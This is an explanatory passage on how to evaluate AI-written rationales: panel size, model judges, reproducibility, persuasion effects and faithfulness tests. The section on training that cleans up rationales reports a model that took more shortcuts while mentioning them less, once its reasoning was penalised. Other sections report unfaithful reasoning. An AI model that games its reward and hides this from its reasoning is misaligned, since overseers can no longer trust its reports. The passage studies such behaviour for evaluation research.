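Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Fair Pay* that language technology researchers focus too narrowly on wages and overlook other risks to crowdworkers. In the emotional-support study, for example, raters read posts by people in distress. Chi and colleagues obtained consent, debriefed the lay participants and submitted the study for institutional review.

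*Beyond Fair Pay* also tries to correct misunderstandings about ethics review that still occur. For example, *Sense and Sensitivity* reports that its study was exempt because it did not involve human-subjects research. Under US rules, however, an exempt study is human-subjects research that needs less oversight, and a study outside that definition needs no exemption. Researchers who hire a panel should ask their review board which category applies before they recruit anyone, even if the raters are well-paid professionals.

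## What happens when raters are removed, replaced or recruited afresh

The tenancy researchers may find that they can afford only two lawyers, or that a language model could serve as the third rater for a few dollars. Another team may later repeat the study with different lawyers. Most of the evidence on how such changes affect results comes from studies whose raters were crowdworkers, students or researchers' colleagues, and only some of it concerns explanations.

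### Removing raters

In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 3,500 short explanations for answers to common-sense questions, such as whether fog or cloud made some vehicles travel slowly. People wrote some of the explanations and GPT-3.5 wrote others. Five crowdworkers rated each explanation on eight criteria. The researchers recruited the raters by testing 700 applicants, taking the best 201 into trial rounds and hand-picking 28.

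The table shows how far these raters agreed on each criterion (Krippendorff's alpha), and how closely one model's labels correlated with their majority vote.

| Criterion | What raters decided | Agreement between people | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer the explanation justifies | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive | Whether it shows how the answers differ | 0.78 | 0.90 |
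| Related | Whether it is relevant | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Overall | One to five stars | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| New information | None, some, sufficient or ample | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | Whether it has any | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Factual | Whether its statements are generally true | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Well written | Whether it is coherent, grammatical and fluent | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The order fits the idea that concrete criteria produce more agreement, since the top criterion nearly has a right answer and the bottom one combines three qualities. But the choice of material also contributed to agreement. The explanations came from eight sources. In three, at least 95% of explanations were contrastive by majority vote, and in the other five at most 2% were, so raters rarely met a doubtful case. Average overall scores also ranged from 1.9 stars for one source to 4.3 for another.

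Brassard and colleagues then removed raters at random and compared the remaining raters' majority vote with that of all five. The correlation was 0.91 with four raters, 0.89 with three and about 0.81 with two. Three raters seem to do almost as well as five.

These correlations are too high to use as a guide, because the smaller panels helped set the standard they were compared with. If five people answered yes/no questions by tossing coins, the majority of any three would correlate at about 0.63 with the majority of all five, because those three cast three of the five votes. The majority of three other people tossing coins would have an expected correlation of zero with that of the five.

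A fairer comparison would use two panels with no members in common. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, then by the Spearman–Brown formula the average ratings from two separate panels of three should correlate at about 0.83 for overall quality and 0.63 for how well written an explanation is. A panel of three would therefore be adequate for some criteria and poor for others.

### Adding or substituting a model judge

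Adding a model's vote to those of two people raised the correlation with the five-person result from about 0.81 to 0.83. Adding a third person raised it to 0.89. With three people already on the panel, the model's vote slightly lowered the correlation, and with four it made almost no difference.

The overlap also distorts this comparison, because the third person voted in the five-person result and the model did not. If one of the three coin-tossers is replaced by an outsider who also tosses a coin, the correlation falls from 0.63 to 0.38, although the outsider is no worse than the person replaced. The gap between 0.89 and 0.83 therefore probably exaggerates how much more a person adds than the model.

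Brassard and colleagues also replaced one of the five raters with a model and recalculated agreement. With GPT-4o, average alpha rose slightly, from 0.570 to 0.587. A rater who always guessed what most people would say would also raise alpha while adding no information, so the increase doesn't show that the model judged better than the person it replaced. Brassard and colleagues advised against replacing people completely, and suggested using models during development and people for the final evaluation.

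The 2024 models are now out of date, but judges in 2026 still do much better on some criteria than on others, as with coherence and terminology in the mental-health study described earlier.

#### A judge of visual claims

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home", and why. A rationale might include the claim that the image shows a well-equipped kitchen. The researchers wanted a judge to decide whether the image supported the claims in each rationale.

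The first judge, GPT-5, agreed with the majority of three human annotators only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.145). In one case it accepted a reference to "security personnel" although the image showed people in ordinary clothes with identification badges. The team rewrote the guidelines to separate what is visible from what a viewer infers, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra. Kappa rose to 0.418, but the team made these changes together, so their separate effects can't be determined.

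They then tested the new judge on 300 fresh rationales.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepted** | 238 | 9 |
| **Judge rejected** | 33 | 20 |

People also accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that the judge accepted, or 96%. That is only about six points higher than if the judge had picked 247 rationales at random, because people accepted 271 of all 300. Kappa for the table is 0.41, close to the earlier figure. The judge accepted 9 of the 29 rationales that people rejected, and people accepted 33 of the 53 that the judge rejected.

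Lee and colleagues put the cost per rationale at about $0.017 for the judge and $0.60 for human evaluation. The human figure is an estimate that assumes three annotators each spend one minute and earn $12 an hour. If three lawyers each spent four minutes at $60 an hour, human evaluation would cost $12 per rationale, about 700 times as much as the judge.

Given these figures, it seems reasonable to use the judge to choose which rationales people read. At the rates in the table, the judge would reject about 177 of 1,000 rationales. If people read only those, the total cost would be about $123 instead of $600. They would find about 67 of the 97 bad rationales and never see the other 30. Researchers who want a rough average could accept missing those 30, but a company that must keep bad advice from tenants probably could not.

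The same paper used GPT-5 to judge an easier question, whether a rationale leads to the model's stated decision. The annotators almost never disagreed, and GPT-5's kappa was 0.992. Even a much smaller model reached 0.973. A judge that performs well on one criterion therefore still needs separate testing on the next.

#### What a judge can add

A model judge can apply the same instructions to thousands of rationales, more than a panel has time to read. It can also flag rationales where its ratings differ from the lawyers', so that they can check whether someone missed a mistake. It is most useful as an additional rater when there are only one or two human raters.

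Adding a model judge to a panel of three lawyers does little to show what other lawyers would think. Running the judge a hundred times shows how much its own scores fluctuate, but it is still a single rater. The three lawyers' preferences would vary just as much with the judge's scores added.

A judge and a panel can agree and both be wrong. Both may mistake a confident tone for sound reasoning, or accept an inference because it seems natural. The "security personnel" assumption is an example, since a hurried person might make it too. If the annotators had made it, the judge's error would have counted as a success. When a judge rejects a rationale that people accept, the people may have missed something. Lee and colleagues call their judge conservative because of such cases, but the table can't show whether the judge was too strict or the annotators were too lenient.

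Tasks with known answers avoid part of this problem. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* hid the citations in explanations and had annotators recover them. Models' annotations correlated with people's. In the tenancy study, rationales with planted errors could test both the lawyers and a judge in the same way.

### Matching scores and matching rankings

A repeated study can match the original's scores, its ranking of the systems, or both. To measure how closely scores match, Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, uses CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) with corrections for small samples:

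CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / mean

Here n is the number of times researchers have run the study, and s* is the standard deviation of the results, corrected for small samples. The correction divides the usual standard deviation by 0.798 for two runs and by 0.886 for three. Lower values are better, and 0 means identical results.

For example, in an experiment by Yao and colleagues (2022), five raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. They gave the researchers' own system an average of 4.71, and a new panel of five later gave it 3.85. Subtracting 1 from both scores, so that the scale starts at 0, gives 3.71 and 2.85. Their mean is 3.28 and their standard deviation is 0.608, so s* is 0.608/0.798 = 0.762. CV* is therefore 100 × 1.125 × 0.762/3.28, or 26.1.

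With only two runs, CV* nearly equals the difference between the two results as a percentage of their mean (0.86/3.28 = 26.2%).

Subtracting the lowest point on the scale matters a lot, because the same scores would otherwise give a CV* of 20.0. Readers can compare CV* values from two papers only if both made this adjustment.

In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. They based these labels on the results of earlier repeats, so a "good" CV* is good by the standards of the field but may still be too high for some purposes.

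Researchers can compare rankings by counting the pairs of systems that stay in the same order. The invented coherence scores below show that CV* can give the opposite impression.

| Panel | Model A | Model B | Mean CV* against first panel | Model A still ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three lawyers | 3.9 | 3.6 | | |
| Three stricter lawyers | 3.3 | 3.1 | 22 | Yes |
| Three equally strict lawyers | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7 | No |

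If the researchers only want to choose the better model, the stricter lawyers confirm the first result despite their worse CV*. Belz and colleagues report that they have never seen an excellent CV* together with a very poor match in rankings, but this could easily happen when two models have similar scores.

### What new panels found

ReproNLP is a series of exercises in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations of computer-written text, usually for a single criterion. The organisers get the materials and details from the original researchers, and the laboratories recruit new raters. The table shows some of the experiments with few raters. Most did not concern rationales, but they show what can happen when the panel changes.

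| Original researchers and criterion | Raters in each run | Response | Mean CV* | Order of systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai, informativeness | 7 | Best and worst of four | 1.1 | Held |
| Yao, readability | 5 | 1 to 5 | 25.9 | Held |
| August, fluency | 2 | 1 to 4 | 26.9 | Held in both repeats |
| Reif, preservation of meaning | 6 | 0 to 100 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 pairs held |
| Gu, overall quality | 4 | Better of two | 33.9 | Held in one repeat, reversed in the other |
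| August, factual errors | 2 | Yes or no | 58.7 | 1 of 3 pairs held |

In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the second panel gave all three text sources lower scores than the first. The researchers' system fell from 4.71 to 3.85, a competing system from 4.08 to 3.14, and the human-written questions and answers from 4.95 to 4.38. Both panels ranked the sources in the same order, so either would have led to the same conclusion about which system wrote more readable text. But if a source had to average at least 4 to be usable, all three would have passed with the first panel and only the human-written text with the second.

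An unchanged order of three systems is not strong evidence by itself, since random scores would produce the same order one time in six. With two systems, as in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, random scores would produce the same order half the time. The panel that reversed the result in that experiment preferred the other system by only 0.03 of a rank.

#### Two raters who saw different errors

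August and colleagues (2022) had two people with internet access check computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. A later team repeated the experiment with two new people.

| System | Both original raters found an error | Both new raters found an error | At least one original rater | At least one new rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
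| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

The original raters found large differences between the systems, but the new raters found almost none. When researchers counted only errors that both raters found, SVM went from the most accurate system to the least. When they counted errors that either rater found, all three systems were level under the new panel.

Agreement within the panels did not reveal this, because each pair of raters shared a standard that differed from the other pair's. The columns imply that the two original raters gave the same answer for about 80% of the definitions, and the two new raters for about 76%.

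Belz and colleagues used language models to check which panel was the outlier. They gave two models the raters' instructions and counted only the errors that both models found. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions, which is the same order as in the original result. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original result is more likely to be close to the truth, but note that the new raters may have been an unusual sample.

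Using models' scores to judge between the two panels is a reasonable first check, but it assumes that the models don't miss the same errors as the original raters. The new raters may have noticed errors that the original raters missed, or they may have counted trivial ones. An answer key from scientists in the relevant fields would be a better way to tell which happened. In the experiment by Reif and colleagues, where one system fell from first place to last, the models' scores didn't clearly support either panel.

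#### Coverage of fact-checking explanations

Of these experiments, the one in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) is the closest to a study of rationales. Atanasova and colleagues trained models to build short explanations from the long reports that fact-checking organisations publish on whether a claim is true. Explain-MT learned to explain and to predict the verdict together, while Explain-Extr learned only to explain.

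Three colleagues of the researchers ranked both models' explanations and a human-written one for coverage. An explanation had good coverage if it contained all the important information. Two teams later repeated the experiment.

In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) recruited three doctoral students with fact-checking experience to rank the explanations for 40 claims. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best.

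| Raters | Human-written | Explain-MT | Explain-Extr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| New three | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |
| New rater 1 | 1.43 | 2.08 | 2.43 |
| New rater 2 | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| New rater 3 | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.88 |

The overall ranking did not change, although one of the three new raters preferred Explain-MT to the human-written explanations. A panel of three such raters would have ranked the model's explanations above those written by professionals.

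The new panel gave all three kinds of explanation worse ranks than the original panel did. The difference comes from ties, because if raters had to give the ranks 1, 2 and 3 every time, the average across the three would always be 2. One original rater's average ranks were so low that this person must have tied at least two explanations for about two-thirds of the claims. The new raters used fewer ties, so their ranks were higher even where they agreed with the original panel about quality.

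Loakman and Lin also compared the two panels' average ranks for individual explanations and found a correlation of about 0.5. On these 40 claims, alpha was 0.27 for the original raters and 0.35 for the new ones, and two panels of three with this level of agreement should correlate at about 0.57. The new raters as a group therefore do not seem to have had a very different idea of coverage. Individual raters in both panels agreed too little for an average of three to be stable.

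A second report titled *ReproHum #0087-01*, by the other team (Gao, Ruan and Wan, 2024), instead found ranks "drastically different" from the original ones and could not confirm one of the original paper's important conclusions. Its examples suggest that the raters understood coverage differently. The definition allows this because it depends on which points are important. Someone who wants to know why a claim is false may need one decisive fact, while someone who wants a summary of the report may need five facts.

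The teams calculated different levels of agreement even for the original raters. Gao and colleagues got 0.12, less than half of Loakman and Lin's figure. The teams may have used different versions of the coefficient or different subsets of the ratings.

For the original study and both repeats, CV* was 28.2, near the upper end of the medium range. For the original and Loakman and Lin's repeat alone, it was 18.5. (Loakman and Lin reported values between about 7 and 9 because they did not shift the ranks to start at 0.) Readers who knew of only one repeat would have thought the result either fairly secure or refuted, depending on which laboratory had done it.

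### Which studies reproduce best

Belz and colleagues compared 26 sets of repeated experiments from 2023 to 2025. Three features went with better reproducibility:

- **More raters.** CV* was below 23 in all but one of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters.
- **Fewer response options.** Seven of the nine experiments with a CV* below 11 gave raters three options or fewer.
- **Relative rating.** Mean CV* was 16.35 for the 11 experiments in which raters compared texts, and 23.06 for the 10 in which they scored each text directly.

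The advantage of relative rating is doubtful because most of the experiments that used it also had large panels. The following are the averages for the same 21 experiments, grouped by number of raters.

| | Relative rating | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 raters | 31.0 (2 experiments) | 27.1 (8 experiments) |
| 7 or more raters | 13.1 (9 experiments) | 7.0 (2 experiments) |
| **All** | **16.35** | **23.06** |

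Direct rating has the lower average in both rows, and relative rating has the lower average overall only because it was so often used with large panels. This is not evidence that direct rating is better, because two of the averages come from only two experiments each and one more result could change them. For example, the table includes one study's ratings of the social acceptability of news headlines, which had a CV* of 10.5. Belz reports elsewhere that the same study's ratings of overall quality had a CV* of 44.8 and that the repeat exactly reversed the order of the systems. Including those ratings would raise the average for direct rating by large panels from 7.0 to 19.6.

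CV* may also favour some kinds of relative rating. When raters pick the best and worst of four texts, one system can gain only if another loses, so the four scores always add up to about zero. In the readability experiment by Yao and colleagues, the second panel lowered all the scores. A strict panel can't do that when picking best and worst, so a low CV* partly reflects how the scores are calculated.

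The opposite happens when raters count things. The two highest values in the comparison, 84.8 and 149.7, came from experiments in which people counted contradicted facts or redundancies. If one panel finds an average of 0.1 redundancies per text and another finds 0.7, CV* is about 150, though the panels differ by only 0.6 redundancies per text.

Results from small panels can reproduce well. Lin and colleagues had three raters score texts directly from 0 to 2, and two laboratories repeated the experiment with three raters each. CV* was 2.8 for non-redundancy, 7.2 for informativeness and 9.9 for fluency. These are among the best results in the comparison, achieved without a large panel or relative rating. But all three criteria come from one original study, so they are not three independent successes. The short scale may have helped, but August and colleagues gave raters who were looking for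 factual errors only two options, and that experiment reproduced badly.

Belz and colleagues suggest another explanation, that harder judgements reproduce less well. Checking a scientific definition for errors takes knowledge and research, while a reader can often see at once that a text repeats itself. This explanation seems plausible, and it would imply that ratings of logical coherence reproduce less well too, because raters have to follow an argument. But nobody assigned these features to experiments at random, and researchers may also be able to afford the fewest raters for difficult criteria.

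In the tenancy study, the researchers could ask a second panel of three lawyers, from another firm, to rate 30 of the rationales. If the new panel scored both models lower but kept model A ahead, the researchers could report the ranking with more confidence and avoid claims about absolute quality. If the new panel put model B ahead, they would learn before publication that the panels disagreed about the ranking.

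### Mistakes in running the experiments

Some results fail to reproduce because the original experiment did not go as its authors described. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, examined six experiments that their project had systematically selected for repetition and found at least one flaw in each. Only a small minority of the researchers they contacted could supply what was needed to repeat an experiment, and there is no reason to think that the others had made fewer mistakes.

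Several flaws were programming errors. In one experiment, people marked factual errors in texts, but the program stored only the last error marked in each sentence, so the count was too low when a sentence had more than one. Another script loaded one system's texts twice and never showed raters those of another system. The authors introduced this mistake while tidying the code for publication, so it didn't affect their own results, but anyone who repeated the study with the published script would have tested the wrong texts.

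In another case, the rating form led to mistakes. Raters had to count the sentences in a text and type one score per sentence, separated by commas. Some entered two scores for a text with three sentences, so researchers couldn't be sure which score belonged to which sentence. Loakman and Lin avoided this kind of error by letting raters choose only 1, 2 or 3 from a menu.

Inappropriate exclusions are a particular danger for small panels. One team had four raters for each text and discarded any score that was more than one median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from their own median) from the median. This removed many ordinary differences of opinion and made agreement look much higher. Thomson and colleagues note that the usual threshold is three deviations, and doubt that it makes sense to look for outliers among four scores.

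With three raters, even the usual threshold of three median absolute deviations fails. Suppose the lawyers give a rationale 4, 4 and 2. The median is 4 and the distances from it are 0, 0 and 2, so the median absolute deviation is 0. The threshold is therefore also 0, and the rule discards the 2. Whenever two lawyers give the same score, the rule would discard any different score from the third, even if only that lawyer had noticed a gap in the argument.

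Other papers contained reporting errors. One reported 50 inputs in each of two conditions, when there were 25 in each. Another gave different percentages for the same result in its text and in a figure.

Repeating a study does not always expose such mistakes. If the second team uses the same faulty program to count errors, it may get the same wrong totals and an excellent CV*. Thomson and colleagues recommend having a second researcher read the code or write a separate version, running a pilot, fixing the rules for exclusions in advance and publishing the raw responses. The tenancy researchers could do most of this in a day. Before the lawyers start, someone who did not prepare the files could check ten items against the models' original output. Once they finish, the same person could recalculate the averages from the 900 scores without looking at the first results.

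## Whether highly rated rationales are correct, faithful or useful

Even if a second panel confirms that model A writes more coherent rationales than model B, the coherence score does not by itself support claims that A's rationales help tenants decide what to do, that its answers are right, or that the rationales show how it reached those answers. Researchers have tested each of these claims in other ways.

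### Whether well-rated explanations help

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explain a program's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The models wrote short explanations from figures on how much each input had raised or lowered a forecast. In an earlier study, explanations by these two models averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality.

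No people took part. Model judges had scored the explanations for quality, and the two models that wrote them also served as the readers. The explanations were of another program's forecast, so they were not rationales in the strict sense. The table shows how often the readers were right.

| Reader's task | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
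| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The differences in the first four rows could easily be due to chance, but the experiments were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from explanations. Estimating the error was also a poor test of the explanations, because an explanation of what drove a forecast may contain nothing about how wrong the forecast is. In addition, 29 of the 60 forecasts in the first two experiments had medium-sized errors, so a reader who always chose "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the readers in either experiment.

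The last row is more worrying. The researchers made past electricity use unusually low in cold seasons and unusually high in warm ones, and the models explained the resulting forecasts as if nothing were wrong. Readers called 70% of these forecasts reliable without an explanation and 85% with one. With explanations, they also accepted slightly more of the sound forecasts, and d′, a standard measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, hardly changed (from 1.12 to 1.09). The explanations seem to have made readers more trusting in general, which is still harmful if their job is to catch bad forecasts.

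Explanations also raised readers' confidence in the second experiment, from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 (p = 0.002). Explanations written for a different week raised it to 3.90, which was not quite significant (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever it contains. They may be right, but these results do not settle the question, and explanations had no significant effect on confidence in the first experiment.

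Similarly, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made human participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

#### Usefulness before and after seeing the explanations

People can change their minds about how useful explanations are after reading some. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers to rate the usefulness and trustworthiness of a system that explains its classifications in words, compared with one that gives only the classification.

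The participants then spent up to an hour judging explanations of why posts were or were not abusive. For each post, they first decided whether a reference explanation was correct. If it was, they rated three model-written explanations against it from 1 to 3. When they afterwards rated the usefulness and trustworthiness of such explanations again, their ratings had fallen by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness.

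The earlier ratings were expectations, so the fall in ratings measures disappointment but does not show that highly rated explanations turned out to be useless. The models were also small and are now old, and no control group answered the questions twice without reading explanations in between.

The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 64% fall from an average of 4 would leave an average of about 1.4, so most participants would have had to choose the lowest score, but the paper reports that share as just "above 30%". The direction of the change is more believable than the percentages.

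Researchers who want to know whether rationales are useful should therefore at least let raters use them before asking how useful they are. Measuring the results is better still. The tenancy researchers could give tenants ten disputes, include rationales for a random half, and count how often the tenants correctly decide whether to challenge the landlord.

### Whether a rationale changes raters' view of the answer

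A panel may accept a wrong answer because the rationale defends it well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 common-sense questions, each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer, and crowdworkers rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table averages the results for the two collections the questions came from.

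| Raters saw | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| An argument for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| An argument against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments for the answers made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers seem less plausible, which cut the gap between them by 44%. Palta and colleagues suggest that when readers see an argument that an obvious answer is "plausible", they start to doubt whether it is more than plausible.

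The difference between ratings with and without a rationale may simply reflect a change of raters, since the ratings without one came from an earlier study with other people. If the new raters avoided the ends of the scale more, right answers would have lost points and wrong answers gained them even if the rationales had no effect. The comparison between arguments for and against doesn't have this problem, because the researchers collected both sets of ratings in the same way. Wrong answers averaged 2.84 with a supporting argument and 1.91 with an opposing one, so the arguments clearly swayed people.

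A score that a housing lawyer gives after reading a rationale may therefore partly reflect how persuasive it is. A lawyer who would have said that the landlord must return the deposit may read a fluent argument for the landlord, come to think the answer is right, and then score the reasoning more generously. Lawyers may resist persuasion better than crowdworkers because they know the rules, but Palta and colleagues fear that models could sway people even more on technical subjects than on common sense.

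#### Asking experts to answer first

The researchers can choose between several orders of work.

| Design | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers read the rationale, then judge the answer | Their opinion after any persuasion | Hides the rationale's influence |
| Lawyers answer the question, read the rationale, then answer again | Which rationales change their minds, and in which direction | Lawyers may defend their first answer |
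| One panel judges answers alone, another sees rationales too | The average effect of rationales | Needs more lawyers, and the panels may differ |

The second design suits a small panel because each lawyer serves as their own comparison. *XForecast* (2024) used it by having people draw forecasts for 20 data series, first without an explanation and then with one. Explanations that an automatic measure had classed as useful improved the forecasts by 5%, while the others made them 11% worse. The researchers could detect that harm only because they had each person's first forecast.

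Answering first would take each lawyer another two and a half hours if each of the 50 tenancy questions took three minutes. At $60 an hour, three lawyers would cost an extra $450. They would also have to finish all their answers before seeing any rationale, since both models answer the same questions.

A lawyer who has just written "no" may look harder for faults in a rationale that concludes "yes". Palta and colleagues report an anchoring effect in which answers rated highly without a rationale were less likely to be rated higher with one. This is weak evidence about lawyers who commit themselves first, because different people gave the ratings with and without rationales. The tenancy researchers could test for this directly by writing equally valid arguments for both sides of a dispute and checking whether lawyers give higher coherence scores to the side they had chosen.

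None of these designs proves that an answer is correct, because all three lawyers may be wrong. Where the law is settled, an answer key with references to statutes and cases is a better standard than the panel's opinion.

### Whether the model used the reasons it gives

As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, readers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone. If two models write the same rationale about faded paint but only one relies on the rule it cites, a lawyer has to give both the same score.

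Researchers can look for the difference by changing the prompt and seeing how the model responds. For example, they can add a hint and check whether the rationale mentions it, as in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). In the tenancy study, researchers could change only "a student" to "a nurse". If the answer changes but neither rationale mentions the tenant's occupation, the rationales have left out something that affected the answer.

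#### RFEval step by step

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, change the reasoning instead of the question. Their test has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, programming and law. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a problem normally. A second model, o3, identifies which answer the reasoning supports and which answer the model finally gives.
2. The researchers run the problem again with a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. The model continues from there.
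3. They drop the problem if the flawed argument supports the answer that the model's own reasoning had favoured, because the test would then have no contrast.
4. They check that each run is consistent. Every part must support the same answer, or the model must identify what was wrong with an earlier part before changing course.
5. They check whether the insertion had any effect, either on the conclusion of the model's reasoning or on its final answer.

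The model counts as faithful on that problem only if both runs are consistent and the insertion had an effect.

Suppose a model normally says a landlord may not charge for faded paint. The researchers insert the argument that any change in a wall's appearance is damage, so the landlord may charge. If the first run was consistent, the results would be as follows.

| The model then... | Consistent? | Any effect? | Faithful? |
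|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the argument and answers "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| accepts the argument but answers "no" without explanation | No | Yes | No |
| argues for "no" without mentioning the mistake | No | No | No |
| points out the mistake, then argues for "no" | Yes | No | No |

The first row shows that a faithful answer can be wrong. The last row shows a weakness in the definition. A model that openly rejects a bad argument and returns to its original answer does what most users would want, but it doesn't meet the definition because its conclusion hasn't changed.

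Han and colleagues tested twelve open models and found 49.7% of the results unfaithful. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, so the weakness in the last row probably doesn't explain most of the total. Models were least often faithful in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and most often in legal decisions (70%), where individual models ranged from 40% to 91%.

Accuracy predicted faithfulness poorly. The correlation between them, adjusted for model and task, was only 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31). Neither an answer key nor a panel can therefore replace an intervention test.

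The test measures how a model reacts to inserted text, which is only indirect evidence of what produced its original answer. It also works only for reasoning that comes before the answer, because a rationale written afterwards can't have caused the answer. To test such a rationale, researchers would have to change the question instead.

#### When training makes rationales look cleaner

Rationales can become less informative while looking better. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any released model.

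Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run with a penalty on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

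A panel that read only the reasoning might have preferred the later version because it contained fewer admissions of cheating. Similarly, if developers trained a model on panel scores and raters marked down rationales that admitted to guessing, the scores could rise as the model learned to omit those admissions.

### Whether a rationale uses an expert's considerations

Experts may also want to know whether a model's explanation relies on the evidence they would use themselves. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this "expert alignment". In its example, a model predicts that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The explanation cites the patient's age (37), high glucose, low blood pressure and visible distress. It sounds reasonable, but clinicians would give little weight to glucose or distress, and being 37 does not raise the risk much.

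To score such explanations, Havaldar and colleagues had a model search the literature for the considerations experts use, and one expert in each field corrected the list. GPT-4o then splits an explanation into claims and compares each one with the list. A full match earns 1 point, a partial match 0.5 and anything else 0, including claims that the patient's data do not support. The score is the average over all claims. If the age counted as a partial match and the blood pressure as a full one, the sepsis explanation would get (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.375.

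Across seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology, four models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.73. Overall, the scores were only weakly related to the accuracy of the models' answers.

With this method, unlike a general relevance score, readers can see which claims earned the points. For the tenancy study, the list might include the length of the tenancy, the condition of the flat at the start and the expected life of the paint. A lawyer who found the paint rationale persuasive might then notice that it left out the six years.

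It also makes several questionable assumptions:

- **The list is right.** Only one expert per field approved it, and other experts might weigh the evidence differently.
- **Experts' considerations are the best ones.** A model that finds a valid new reason gets no credit for it.
- **Omissions don't matter.** An explanation that mentions only low blood pressure would score 1, although it ignores everything else about the patient.
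- **The scorer is reliable.** Doctoral students in machine learning mostly accepted GPT-4o's matches, but the kappa between them was only 0.41.

A high score on Havaldar and colleagues' measure shows only that a model's text resembles an expert's, not that the model used the considerations in that text. They nevertheless describe a high score as a sign that the model "thinks like an expert".

### What can be said for ratings

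Ratings still have a use despite these experiments. A correct and faithful rationale is little use to a tenant who can't follow it, and only readers can say whether they follow it. Many users may also care more about the argument than about how the model works. In the abusive-language study, 73% of participants wanted explanations that made sense by the standards of human reasoning, while 20% wanted them to match the model's reasoning. One participant said that an explanation should "guide my own reasoning".

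Raters can also judge usefulness fairly well when they know the right answer. In a second part of the *XForecast* study, people judged whether each explanation was useful after seeing the correct forecast. Their judgements agreed moderately with the automatic measure (kappa 0.58), but the researchers had chosen examples on which two automatic measures agreed, so these may have been easy cases.

A panel can check facts and inferences too, but the rating form must include these checks. Under the anchored coherence scale described earlier, lawyers are told to assume that the stated rules are true, so a rationale that invents a law could properly get a 5. The researchers could add a separate task in which lawyers mark each legal statement as true, false or impossible to judge, and look up any they are unsure of. This takes longer than scoring from 1 to 5, but it produces a list of errors that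 others can verify.

The table below shows which conclusions ratings alone can support and which need a second measure, assuming that the panel is suitable and its scores are reliable.

| Conclusion | Are ratings enough? | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Readers find the rationale clear | Yes, if the raters are like the intended readers | None |
| The rationale keeps to the question | Yes | None |
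| Its conclusions follow from its stated reasons | Yes, if raters check each step | None, though planted errors can test the raters |
| Its facts and legal rules are correct | Only if raters check each statement | Statutes, cases or other sources |
| It uses the considerations an expert would | Only if raters work from an agreed list | A list that several experts have approved |
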